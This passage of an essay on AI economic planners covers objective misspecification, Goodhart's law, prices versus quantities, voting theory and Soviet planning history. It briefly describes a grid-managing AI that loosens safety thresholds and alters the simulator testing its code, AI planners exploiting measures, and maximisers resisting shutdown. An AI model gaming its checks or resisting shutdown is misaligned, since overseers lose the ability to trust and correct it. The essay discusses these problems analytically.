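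*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that ordinary statistical error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart was writing about what happens when governments act on a pattern, which is close to the Lucas critique. A planner still benefits from separating the four categories, because they need different remedies. Discounting helps with ordinary error, but it does nothing to stop people from gaming a target, as the cobra breeders did, and that requires inspectors.

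An AI planner can also exploit a measure itself, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) records for existing systems.

### The omitted-value theorem

The two-good economy lost only 10 (210 minus 200) because the river was not counted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such a loss has no limit.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and hands a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared AI designers to people who draft contracts, since neither can write down everything they intend. The model has three main assumptions:

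- More of any attribute is always better.
- All the attributes compete for limited resources.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the highest score available.

The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum. If some clean water remained above the minimum, for example, the robot could score higher by using up a little of it and putting the freed resources into something the objective counts, so that state would not be final.

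The second theorem gives the condition under which the omissions always matter. For any level of wellbeing, the set of worlds that are both possible and at least that good has to be compact, which roughly means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. When this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives wellbeing below any given level. When it fails, there is at least one incomplete objective for which this doesn't happen. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Each further unit of what the robot counts adds less to wellbeing, while the omitted things keep shrinking.

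Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Each gets a score, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. As the system shifts resources, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20, the best possible. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, lower than at the start. An economic planner could likewise produce several good years before doing harm, so a successful trial wouldn't prove that its objective was safe.

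The theorem is a serious warning, but it is less alarming for a real economy than it sounds. Some of the things left out of a target support the things it counts. A planner that maximises output has reason to keep its workers healthy, at least while it needs workers. Other limits can also stop the planner early, as in the two-good economy, where it ran out of hours and carbon after 20 units of B. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the problem and the worst case, but not the size of the loss in a particular country.

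Omission is only one kind of mistake. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a classification that includes misweighting, as when an objective includes the river but values it at a tenth of its worth, and errors of scope, as when the objective counts pollution only near the monitoring stations.

In the first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer, the planner leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the two-good economy, this would mean making no B and keeping the river clean. This is difficult because somebody has to protect many things without knowing what they are.

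People could instead keep revising the objective. At each review, they would choose the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. Each round then makes people better off, provided that the planner wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If the planner can waste resources, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. The speed condition may be hard to meet in an economy. If ministers review the targets once a year, using statistics that are months old, an AI that can reorganise supply chains in a week could do a lot of damage between reviews. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but only if the assumptions of both hold.

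*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the argument by modelling an agent with limited resources whose evaluators check only some aspects of quality. If the evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, the weight the agent gives to an unchecked aspect falls from w to (1 − λ)w, so it puts too little effort into that aspect. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed much the same for human employees in 1991.

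Wang and Huang add that the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A planner that can adjust thousands of prices, taxes and quotas would have millions of pairs to check. But their main result proves only that a planner will fall short of a perfect one, as every ministry does, so it doesn't show that people would be better off without the planner.

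*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about very capable systems with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. Such an objective has to contain enough information to identify an acceptable outcome, as well as alternatives in case that outcome is unattainable. In a complicated world, that could take more information than anyone could supply. In the paper's example, an AI that runs an electricity grid's software has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code.

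Engineers could ban both tricks once they knew of them, but there would be others. The basic theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about similar outcomes, which is unrealistic. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information required could still be enormous. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, a system that optimises only a little can do better than no system at all, even if its objective contains very little information. A planner should probably limit how hard it optimises, since nobody will write a perfect objective.

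### When growth meets a flat cap

So far the trouble has come from what the objective omits. Explicit targets can also conflict with one another.

A growth target compounds. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and is 19 times as large after a century. If a resource cap stays flat, resource use per unit of output has to fall by 2.9% every year (1 − 1/1.03) for both rules to hold.

Suppose the economy that produces $1,000 billion a year and emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide now has a flat cap of 525 million tonnes, 5% above its current emissions. If output grows by 3% a year and emissions per dollar fall by only 2%, total emissions grow by 0.94% a year, because 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094. They reach 524 million tonnes in the fifth year, so the planner meets both targets until then. In the sixth year, 3% growth would raise emissions to 529 million tonnes, so no plan can meet both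 targets.

An optimisation program will normally report at this point that the problem has no solution. What happens next depends on what instructions, if any, someone has given it for this case.

One option is to rank the rules strictly, so the planner satisfies the most important one first and then does as well as it can on the next. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AI system's goals this way, so its ordinary task counts only after several safety goals. If the emissions cap comes first, growth drops to 2.2% in the sixth year and about 2% after that. If growth comes first, emissions exceed the cap by 4 million tonnes in the sixth year and by 56 million ten years later. A strict ranking is also extreme, since a planner that puts the cap first would give up any amount of growth to avoid exceeding it by a single tonne.

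A formula can instead penalise the planner for each target it misses. In the sixth year, producing about $2,260 of output emits one tonne. Suppose the planner loses one point for each dollar of output below the growth target and a fixed number of points for each tonne of emissions over the cap. The planner will break the cap to meet the growth target if the penalty per tonne is below about 2,260 points, and will keep to the cap and miss the growth target if it is above that. A small change in the penalty can therefore reverse the plan. Penalties that rise steeply with the size of the miss would produce a compromise.

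The planner could also relax both rules as little as possible. If it lets output fall short and emissions run over by the same percentage, the smallest possible miss is about 0.4% for each.

| Rule in the sixth year | Growth | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap first | 2.2% | 525 |
| Growth first | 3.0% | 529 |
| Equal percentage miss | 2.6% | 527 |

All three plans use the same data and technology. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one, and different people lose under each, so the ordering is a political choice. Slower growth may mean lower wages or fewer hospitals, while higher emissions harm people who live on low-lying coasts, many of them in other countries. The equal-percentage rule isn't neutral either, because its result depends on the choice of units. A shortfall of 0.4% of output is also a shortfall of about 13% of the growth rate, and a planner that balanced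 the misses on that basis would allow more emissions. If politicians don't choose an ordering in advance, the planner may use a default set by a programmer.

The conflict also gives a planner more reason to exploit the definitions. If two parents pay each other to look after their children, GDP rises without adding to emissions. If a country closes its cement works and imports the cement, its own emissions fall, but global emissions may not. A planner struggling to meet both rules would favour such plans because they help it do so on paper.

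A margin rule can make it harder to grow under a flat resource cap, because that growth depends on saving fuel and the rule weakens the reason to save it. If a bakery held to a profit margin of 8% of costs buys a more efficient oven and its costs fall from $100 to $90, its profit falls from $8 to $7.20.

### Hard caps and charges

A penalty on each tonne works like the surcharge that Parson's correcting planner would add to a sale. A government can limit emissions by setting the quantity and letting the cost vary, or by setting a charge and letting the quantity vary. The economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

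If the planner knew everything, it wouldn't matter. For every quantity there is normally a price that leads firms to produce exactly that much, and Weitzman points out that the planner needs the same information to find either. The difference appears when the planner has to decide before it knows what cutting emissions will cost. He measured the advantage of a price over a quantity as

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

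Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as firms cut more. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of cutting another tonne changes, and it is negative because each further tonne cut normally does less good than the one before. If Δ is positive, the charge is better.

Suppose the planner expects the best cut to be 50 million tonnes, where one more tonne would cost $100 and prevent $100 of damage. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower than expected, and it rises by $2 for each extra million tonnes cut. Firms cut 50 million tonnes either way under a cap, but under a charge of $100 a tonne they cut 40 million if costs are high and 60 million if costs are low.

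If the benefit of another tonne falls by only $0.50 per million tonnes, the formula gives 400 × (−0.5 + 2) / 8, so the charge is better by $75 million. The exact number of tonnes cut matters little in this case, and a charge lets firms cut less when cutting is expensive. If the benefit falls by $6 per million tonnes, the formula gives 400 × (−6 + 2) / 8, and the cap is better by $200 million because missing the right quantity by 10 million tonnes does more harm than the flexibility is worth.

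Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, confirmed that several governments whose pollution crosses borders can each use the same comparison of slopes if their uncertainties are independent. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

Some of Weitzman's examples favour planning by quantity. If a factory runs short of a special kind of ball bearing, machines stand idle all along the production chain, so the benefit curve has a sharp bend at the planned amount. A river may have a level of pollution at which it becomes unfit for swimming. Prices also work badly where marginal costs are nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price causes a huge change in output. The two-good economy is an extreme case, because its prices gave the firm making A no reason to stop at 60 units. Weitzman adds that companies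 almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and leaving departments to maximise profit.

Charges do better with many independent producers, because the firms that can cut cheaply do most of the cutting. A cap with tradable permits would have much of this advantage, since firms that find cutting expensive could buy permits from the others.

A charge also suits carbon emissions over a single year. Carbon dioxide accumulates for centuries, so one year's emissions change the total only slightly, and each tonne does about the same damage. Over several decades, the case for a cap is stronger. If output doubles, emissions may well rise under an unchanged charge, whereas under a cap they stay within the limit and the shadow price rises instead.

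An AI planner could adjust its charges every day, which would weaken the case for caps. Weitzman notes that the choice between charges and caps stops mattering if planners can revise their instructions continually and producers respond at once. The second condition is harder to meet, because a steelworks takes years to replace its furnaces even if software can change a carbon charge in a second.

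Also, a cap protects nature only if somebody knows what level is safe. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe Weitzman's later result that taxes work better than quotas in fisheries when the number of young fish is uncertain. A fixed quota allows the same catch from a small stock as from a large one. Under a tax, boats can stop earlier when fish are scarce, because each fish costs more to catch.

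Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* looks for a schedule of payments to replace a single price or quota. He had dismissed such schedules in 1974 as too complicated to use. A computer could handle them easily, but managers who have to plan around them might still find them confusing.

### Aiming for enough

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues object to maximising at all in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. AI researchers use "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI systems act on human values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this problem is partly economic, because an AI built in an economy that rewards endless growth is likely to pursue endless growth too.

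Their alternative is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that is good enough. They define it as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. A surplus on one threshold can't make up for a shortfall on another. The thresholds come from Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram in which a good economy stays between two rings. The inner ring marks social minimums, such as health and education, and the outer ring marks environmental limits, such as those on climate change and water use.

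The best argument for giving a planner a list of minimums is that it could in principle meet them, for example by providing everyone with enough food, heating and schooling. A system that maximises GDP never reaches a point where output is enough. Nor does one with a growth target, even as a constraint, because the required output rises every year. A list of minimums also covers many things that GDP omits.

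But satisficing doesn't protect anything still missing from the list. Suppose the two-good planner only has to reach a measured value of 200 within the carbon cap of 70 tonnes, and nobody counts damage to the river. A plan to make 50 units of B has a measured value of 225 and uses 25 tonnes, so it passes. Counting the damage to the river, it is worth 50, far less than the 200 that the maximising planner achieved. If the planner takes the first plan that passes, the result depends on where it starts looking.

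A quantilizer deals with part of this problem by choosing at random among the best few per cent of options, which makes a rare and strange plan unlikely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both methods and predicts that they would reduce performance too much. That may be too pessimistic for a planner, since the plan furthest from every limit in the Mongolian study lowered GDP by less than 0.3%. Goldilocks' Law also suggests that some restraint is worth the lost performance, although it doesn't show how much restraint.

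Thresholds are also proxies, so a planner can meet a minimum for education by enrolling children in schools that teach them very little. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Goodhart's law, the regulator accepts any state that scores above a threshold, and the distortion grows as the threshold rises. The grid AI in Marklund and colleagues' example also worked by loosening thresholds. A modest threshold still has an advantage over a maximum, because a planner who has passed it gains nothing by cheating further.

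Thresholds that are hard to meet lose that advantage. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a simple learning system never stops exploring if its satisfaction level is too high. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity is already exceeding seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. A planner told to get into the Doughnut would therefore start by failing on both sides, perhaps for decades. Because the thresholds are not allowed to offset one another, it would also have no rule for deciding which failure to reduce first, which is the sixth-year problem with many more targets.

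Resource caps are the stronger part of the proposal. Officials can count tonnes of coal at the mine or the port much more easily than they can measure health. Caps also deal with the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. O'Neill and colleagues suggest energy limits for data centres and "compute budgets" for AI itself, alongside taxes on environmental damage. They write that caps "guarantee sustainability", but this is true only of the resources that officials count, and only if the limits are right and enforceable. In the two-good economy, for example, the stricter carbon cap reduced carbon but doubled the damage to the river.

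O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide what is "enough" through citizens' assemblies and direct votes, with AI supplying a range of options. A vote can set a limit in tonnes or a minimum income. Voters would also have to rank these thresholds for years when the planner can't meet them all.

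## Theory: who sets the objectives and who can change them

A market economy never has to rank its goals in this way. Nobody decides how much a pensioner's heating matters compared with a student's train fare, because each of them spends what they have and society accepts the result. Parson points out that economists can call this result good without stating a welfare function, but only if they assume that what people buy shows what is good for them and judge outcomes by a modest standard, Pareto optimality. An economy meets that standard when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true even if one person owns nearly everything.

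A planner with a narrow job could rely on the same assumptions. Suppose a builder would pay up to $140 for a tonne of cement, the cement plant would accept $90, and the carbon emitted in making it does $30 of damage. The trade is worth $20 after the damage, and Parson's correcting planner could give each side $10 without knowing anything else about them. But if it gives a poor buyer more than a rich one, somebody has to specify whose gain counts for more. An ambitious planner therefore needs an explicit welfare function, which means measuring how well each person is doing and combining the results.

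### Measuring one person's welfare

People often buy things that are bad for them or that they later regret, and some companies make their money from this. A planner that treated every purchase as proof that the buyer was better off would repeat these mistakes, but overruling people's purchases would mean telling them how to live.

Parson's compromise works through prices. Max might raise the price of a third drink, which the drinker could still buy, and pay the surcharge into the drinker's own pension or health care. Parson admits that this is a lot of power over someone's life, and says Max should use it only to serve what the drinker would want on reflection. He proposes that Max learn this from a personal AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which would observe its owner, ask about past choices and future hopes, and pass on only what the planner needs.

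This protects privacy fairly well, but Mini-Max is supposed to both guard its owner's welfare and report it accurately, and those two jobs conflict. If Max is gentler with people who would suffer most from a high fuel price, a loyal assistant has a reason to exaggerate its owner's suffering. The lecturers in Fernández-Villaverde's department exaggerated in much the same way when they asked for small classes.

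### Adding welfare up

Even perfect reports would leave the question of how to combine them. Parson thinks a liberal state would have to use some kind of weighted sum. Economists often write such a sum in terms of incomes, y₁ and y₂ for a country of two people, with a number ε for how much the planner dislikes inequality:

W = (y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε)

Suppose one plan gives the two people incomes of 20 and 80, and another gives them 40 and 50. If ε is 0, the planner adds up the incomes and chooses the first plan, by 100 to 90. If ε is 1, the formula becomes a sum of logarithms, in which doubling anyone's income counts equally, and the planner chooses the second. The choice flips when ε is a little above 0.5, and no measurement of the economy can show whether ε should be above or below that point.

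Parson suggests that four such numbers might come close to specifying the whole function: aversion to inequality, the discount rate, aversion to risk, and the weight on material consumption, which Max has instead of a growth target. The discount rate sets how much the future counts. At 1% a year, $1 million of flood damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today, and at 5% it counts as about $7,600.

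Reducing politics to four numbers would make the choice much easier for voters to understand. Parson says people should be sceptical of his optimism about this because so much is at stake.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to what any method of combining people's views can do. His theorem, in its now standard form, concerns rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. The rankings may contain ties, but they have to cover every option and be consistent, so that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

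- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, so does society.
- Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X and Y, whatever they think of other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes society's, whatever everyone else thinks.

Majority voting shows what can go wrong. When growth and the emissions cap collided in the sixth year, the planner had three plans, which put the cap first, put growth first or missed both by an equal percentage. Suppose voters fall into three groups of the same size:

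| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cap first | Equal miss | Growth first |
| 2 | Equal miss | Growth first | Cap first |
| 3 | Growth first | Cap first | Equal miss |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer "cap first" to "equal miss". Groups 1 and 2 prefer "equal miss" to "growth first". Groups 2 and 3 prefer "growth first" to "cap first". Every plan loses to another by two to one, so there is no best plan for the AI to find. If officials vote between two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third plan wins, so whoever sets the agenda picks the result. A parliament can cope by passing one plan this year and another the next, but an optimiser needs a definite instruction.

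The theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to work whatever people think. It doesn't show that cycles like this are common or that voting is pointless, and there are several ways around it.

One way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than the order in which people rank the plans. If the planner also knows how much each person would gain or lose, on a scale that means the same for everyone, it can add these amounts up and always get a consistent ranking. Parson's weighted sum does this. But somebody has to choose the common scale, and people have a reason to exaggerate.

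The cycle can also be avoided when people's preferences follow a pattern. "Equal miss" lies between the other two plans, and only group 3 ranks it last, perhaps because it breaks both promises. If nobody ranked the middle plan last, the cycle could not occur. More generally, if everyone has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it, majority voting picks the favourite of the voter in the middle. Preferences in a vote on a single number, such as a carbon cap, probably come close to this pattern.

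That makes Parson's idea of voting on a few numbers attractive, but the numbers interact. Suppose one voter wants high growth and a loose cap, another wants low growth and a tight cap, and a third wants high growth and a tight cap because she trusts technology to reconcile them. In separate votes, high growth and the tight cap each win by two to one, even though two of the three voters reject the combination and it may be impossible to achieve. The planner could work out which packages are feasible and let people vote on those instead, but majority votes on whole packages can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

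### Who could choose the numbers

Parson lists several bodies that could set the objectives. A legislature could write them into a statute and revise them periodically, or give an expert agency broad aims and let it fill in the figures. Experts are good at showing what follows from a discount rate of 1% or 5%, but they have no special knowledge of how much people owe to those born a century from now. An agency that chose the rate would therefore be making a political decision.

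Elected governments have a better claim to set the planner's discount rate, but they also want to win elections. A government with a year left in office could raise the rate, and the planner would shift resources from new power stations to consumer goods. Voters would notice the extra goods well before the lack of new power stations.

A referendum could let people divide the budget directly, say between health, education and defence. If each sector gets the average of what people ask for, the shares add up to 100%, but voters can gain by exaggerating. A voter who wants 40% for health, and knows that the other two voters will each ask for 30%, can get it by asking for 60%. Using the middle answer for each sector removes most of the gain from exaggerating, but the shares may not add up to 100%. If three voters each want 60% for a different sector and 20% for the other two, the middle answer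 is 20% for every sector, and 40% of the budget is left unallocated.

Randomly chosen citizens' juries, another of Parson's options, would have time to study the numbers, but their views would sometimes differ from the public's by chance. If 55% of the country wants a tighter cap, a jury of 101 people would start with a majority against it about one time in six. Bigger juries would make this less likely, and jurors might change their minds once they heard the evidence.

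The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the people affected by an AI system should choose its objective. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that most controversial systems do what their owners intended. For example, a program that screens out job applicants who might join a union is working correctly, and the dispute is about whether anyone should want that. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs sets the objective.

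Giving people individual rights over their data would not change this. In Kasy's example, a health insurer learns to predict a disease from records that people share voluntarily, using a method that reveals nothing about any one person. Nobody loses anything by sharing their own record, but the insurer can then refuse everyone who fits the pattern. Kasy therefore wants collective control, either through randomly chosen panels that meet regularly or through "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust.

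Kasy is right that many disputes about AI are disputes between people, but the omitted-value theorem describes a planner whose objective could fail everyone. His remedy is a stakeholder panel, but if power follows data and computers, as he argues, a panel that can vote but controls neither depends on the owners to obey it. A planner that runs a whole economy also affects everyone in the country and many people outside it, so its stakeholder panel would look much like a parliament.

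### The Soviet search for a criterion

Soviet economists already had the mathematics for planning when they ran into the problem of choosing an objective. Kantorovich wanted to use linear programming for the whole country as well as for single factories, and *In the service of plenty* describes how this brought him into conflict with the Marxist political economists who ran the national institutions. From 1963 to the mid-1980s, economists based mainly at the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow worked on a scheme for an optimal national plan, in which shadow prices would guide lower-level decisions. Shadow prices depend on the objective, so the scheme needed what its designers called an optimality criterion, but they disagreed over what it should be.

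Kantorovich's models maximised the number of complete sets of goods, in fixed proportions. Viktor Novozhilov wanted to meet a required output with as little labour as possible. Others wanted to maximise the welfare of consumers, which critics thought too close to Western economics. In the two-good economy, with its 100 hours of labour and its cap of 70 tonnes, criteria like these give three different plans:

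| Criterion | Plan | Hours used | Tonnes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value to consumers | 60 A and 20 B | 100 | 70 |
| Most sets of one A and one B | 33⅓ A and 33⅓ B | 100 | 50 |
| Fewest hours for a value of 210 | 70 A | 70 | 70 |

Changing the criterion also changes the shadow prices. A tonne of carbon has a shadow price of 1 under the first criterion. Under the second its shadow price is 0, because the plan it produces leaves 20 tonnes unused. A factory manager who followed these prices would save carbon under the first criterion and ignore it under the second. Kantorovich's criterion also doesn't specify who decides what goes into a set.

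Communist Party congresses supported the scheme in 1966 and 1971, but the planning authorities tried only some of its methods and never adopted it as a whole. The missing criterion was probably only one reason, since officials and rival economists had other reasons to resist. But even though the one-party state did not have to win a vote on its objective, its economists could not settle on one that a computer could use.

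### Benanav's case for several criteria

The social scientist Aaron Benanav thinks it is a mistake to seek a single criterion for organising production. In his view, capitalism uses profit and Soviet planning used gross output, and both have neglected much of what people want, such as less exhausting jobs, cleaner air or more beautiful cities.

In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) proposes that society set aside a fixed share of its resources for investment each year, perhaps 20%, and divide it among some twenty boards for sectors such as health and energy. Workers, users and communities would elect the boards' members. Firms would propose projects, stating the costs in money and the benefits in kind. Technical reviewers would rule out any project that costs more and delivers less than another. Board members would vote on the rest because, Benanav argues, no formula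 can choose among them. They could veto projects that violate values people care about, and force run-offs between incompatible projects.

Suppose three housing projects cost the same. Project X provides 500 homes and saves 2,000 tonnes of carbon, project Y provides 300 homes and saves 6,000 tonnes, and project Z provides 250 homes and saves 5,000 tonnes. The reviewers can reject Z, because Y is better on both counts. Choosing between X and Y means deciding whether 200 more homes are worth giving up 4,000 tonnes of carbon savings. Members can vote for the same project for different reasons, even if they have never agreed on the value of a tonne.

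This is a good answer to Arrow's theorem, since it gives up the demand for one consistent ranking. Benanav accepts that the results will be partly incoherent and calls this a virtue, because it lets society move forward while people go on disagreeing. But incoherent choices can waste carbon savings, a mistake that a planner with a single price for carbon would avoid. Suppose the housing board chooses X, giving up 4,000 tonnes of savings for 200 homes, while another board turns down 200 homes to save 1,000 tonnes. If both had chosen the other way, the country would have the same number of homes and would save 3,000 more tonnes.

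Benanav's "Data Matrix", a public database that forecasts the effects of different investments, might expose such cases. In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, he insists that it would only inform decisions, never make them. An AI could run it without having any objective for the economy.

The writer Evgeny Morozov had attacked the proposal in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argued that people discover what they value partly by using a technology, so no board can weigh the values beforehand. For example, nobody voted on what chatbots should mean for teaching or friendship, and people are working it out by using them. He also wrote that Benanav still relied on a single criterion, that every decision must pass through the correct democratic procedure.

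Benanav replied that his boards would choose between rival projects, and that values would change as people saw the results. Firms could experiment freely within their operating budgets. A school could try existing AI tools, for example. But a custom system for a whole district might take 20 to 30 million points (the currency firms would use) out of an education budget of 100 million, and someone would have to decide what to give up for it.

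In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov objected that firms with strict budgets would still have to put efficiency first, that values handed down by distant committees would feel alien, and that Benanav had not explained how to bring his system about. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) has since proposed a sequence of reforms, each meant to shift the balance of power enough to make the next one possible.

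Benanav has the better argument about budgets, because any economy with limited steel and labour has to reject some projects. Morozov's point about values is stronger, but it is a bigger problem for a planner with fixed weights than for boards that vote again every year. Even a perfect welfare function will go out of date if people's values change as they live with a plan.

### Capture and concentrated power

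People will try to influence the objective whoever sets it, and Parson considers this the biggest risk of the objective function. One of Max's main jobs is to stop firms from making money through market power, but they would have more to gain from influencing how its objective is defined than from any market. In an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, a change that moved 0.1% of output to one industry would be worth $1 billion a year to that industry. Voting only on a few broad numbers helps, because nobody can use the national discount rate to favour one steel company. But many technical steps lie between those numbers and the price of steel, and Parson suggests little to protect those steps beyond vigilance, openness and a right of appeal.

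Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, examine those steps using public choice theory, which assumes that officials pursue their own interests as other people do. They expect power to move from elected politicians to programmers. Suppose a parliament tells the planner to protect health. If a programmer writes this as a rule to preserve life, the planner will give a dying patient a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and adds two or three months of life. The planner will instead treat patients with better prospects if the rule is to get the most health from each dollar. Parliament voted for neither rule, and its members may have to rely on the programmers to tell them what the code does. People who control the flow of data have a separate power, because they can change the plan by changing the data the planner receives.

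Gmeiner and Harper conclude that comprehensive planning is incompatible with democratic government, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. Civil servants who draft tax rules have similar discretion, and legislatures tolerate it, although a planner's code would have a wider reach, affecting every price and every job.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, argues that concentrated power would be a major worry even if an AI could do everything that markets do. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so the famine was not the result of miscalculation. Better computers would not have saved anyone, and might have helped the state find more grain. The example shows that knowledge alone does not make a planner safe, but because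 it involves a dictator, it is weaker evidence about a planner that answers to voters.

Acemoglu also sees that markets may not keep power dispersed, because a few very large companies lead AI development. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how this economic centralisation could spread into politics. When profits are concentrated in a few firms, those firms can spend more on lobbying. If they also run the systems that people use to search for and summarise the news, they influence what voters know. Over time, the weaker incentive to learn skills could also reduce political participation, because less educated populations tend to take less part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the centre to account than on centralisation itself.

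The best reply from advocates of planning is that if AI is going to concentrate economic decisions anyway, people may have more say over a public planner whose objective they can vote on than over a private one that answers to shareholders. This reply works only if voters can still change the planner's objective after it has become powerful.

### Rules for changing the planner

The obvious protection is a rule for amending the objective, but it is difficult to decide how hard amendment should be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports frequent revision, because any fixed list of goals leaves something out. But if a simple majority can change everything, a government can adjust the discount rate before each election. One solution would be to let a legislature change the numbers every year but require a larger majority, or two votes with an election in between, to change how the planner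 measures welfare. This would probably restrain ordinary politicians, but it would be less effective against a planner that helps to inform voters, since a planner that scores well under the present objective would usually score worse if people replaced that objective. The people who run the vote would need sources of information that the planner does not control.

Expiry dates deal with bad rules that nobody gets round to changing. Benanav's framework would organise large projects, such as greening the economy, through five-year mandates that people would have to renew. If a planner's objective had an expiry date, the date's effect would depend on what happened without renewal. If the old objective simply continued, the date would have no effect. If the planner stopped and deliveries stopped with it, legislators would renew whatever objective was put to them. A safer default might freeze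 the numbers and forbid major new projects until the legislature agrees, although anyone who liked the frozen numbers would then have a reason to block agreement.

Separating powers would address Gmeiner and Harper's worry about programmers. One body could set the objective, another write the code, a third collect the data and a fourth audit the results. To avoid relying on the programmers' word, the auditors could hire two teams to turn the same law into code independently, run both versions and ask the legislature to decide wherever the plans differed, as they would over the cancer drug. The weak point is the auditors' funding, because in a fully planned economy their salaries and computers come out of the plan. They would need a budget that the planner couldn't change.

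Gmeiner and Harper suggest limiting how much the system can change at once. This gives people more time to respond but does not limit the total change. A planner allowed to raise a price by only 2% a month can still raise it by 27% in a year.

All these rules need someone able to enforce them. Governments have listened to their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme scenario in which AI and robots end that dependence, and the elite that controls them has little reason to preserve democratic institutions. The paper presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast. But if it is even partly right, a strike would be a much weaker threat in an automated economy, and a country would do well to settle its rules before it hands the work over to machines.

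The last resort is to switch the planner off. A system that tries to maximise anything has a reason to resist this, because it can't raise its score once it is off. Some designs for AI systems therefore rank obeying a shutdown order above the system's ordinary task. Even if the planner stops when told, people still have to be able to live without it.

How easily they could do so depends on which of Parson's planners they have. If a country turns off a correcting planner, the surcharges disappear and pollution rises, but firms go on trading at prices they have agreed themselves. If it turns off a price planner, firms still know their suppliers and customers but have to work out prices again. If it turns off a quantity planner, the managers of a cement works don't know where their limestone will come from or who needs the cement. A government with a quantity planner would hardly dare to use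 its legal right to turn it off, and would grow more reluctant each year as the people who remembered how to run things without it retired. It could keep the option usable by running one region without the planner for a few weeks every year, though it would lose some output.

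## The record of economies run on plan targets

The Soviet Union planned its economy by quantity for about sixty years, using paper forms and, towards the end, some computers. The Communist Party leadership set the priorities, the State Planning Committee (Gosplan) turned them into output targets, and ministries divided the targets among factories and farms. The targets had legal force. China still sets targets for growth and energy use, although markets now determine most of its prices.

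### What planning achieved

Planning has had real successes. Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940, and the economic historian Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), counted the Soviet Union among the most successful developing economies of the century. In 1942, after losing much of its territory, the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany. Feygin (2017), in *Reforming The Cold War State*, writes that the Soviet institutions of the 1930s were designed to mobilise people for industry and war, and that they worked. The United States government also used planning, allocating steel, copper and aluminium by quantity from 1943 so that weapons makers got them first.

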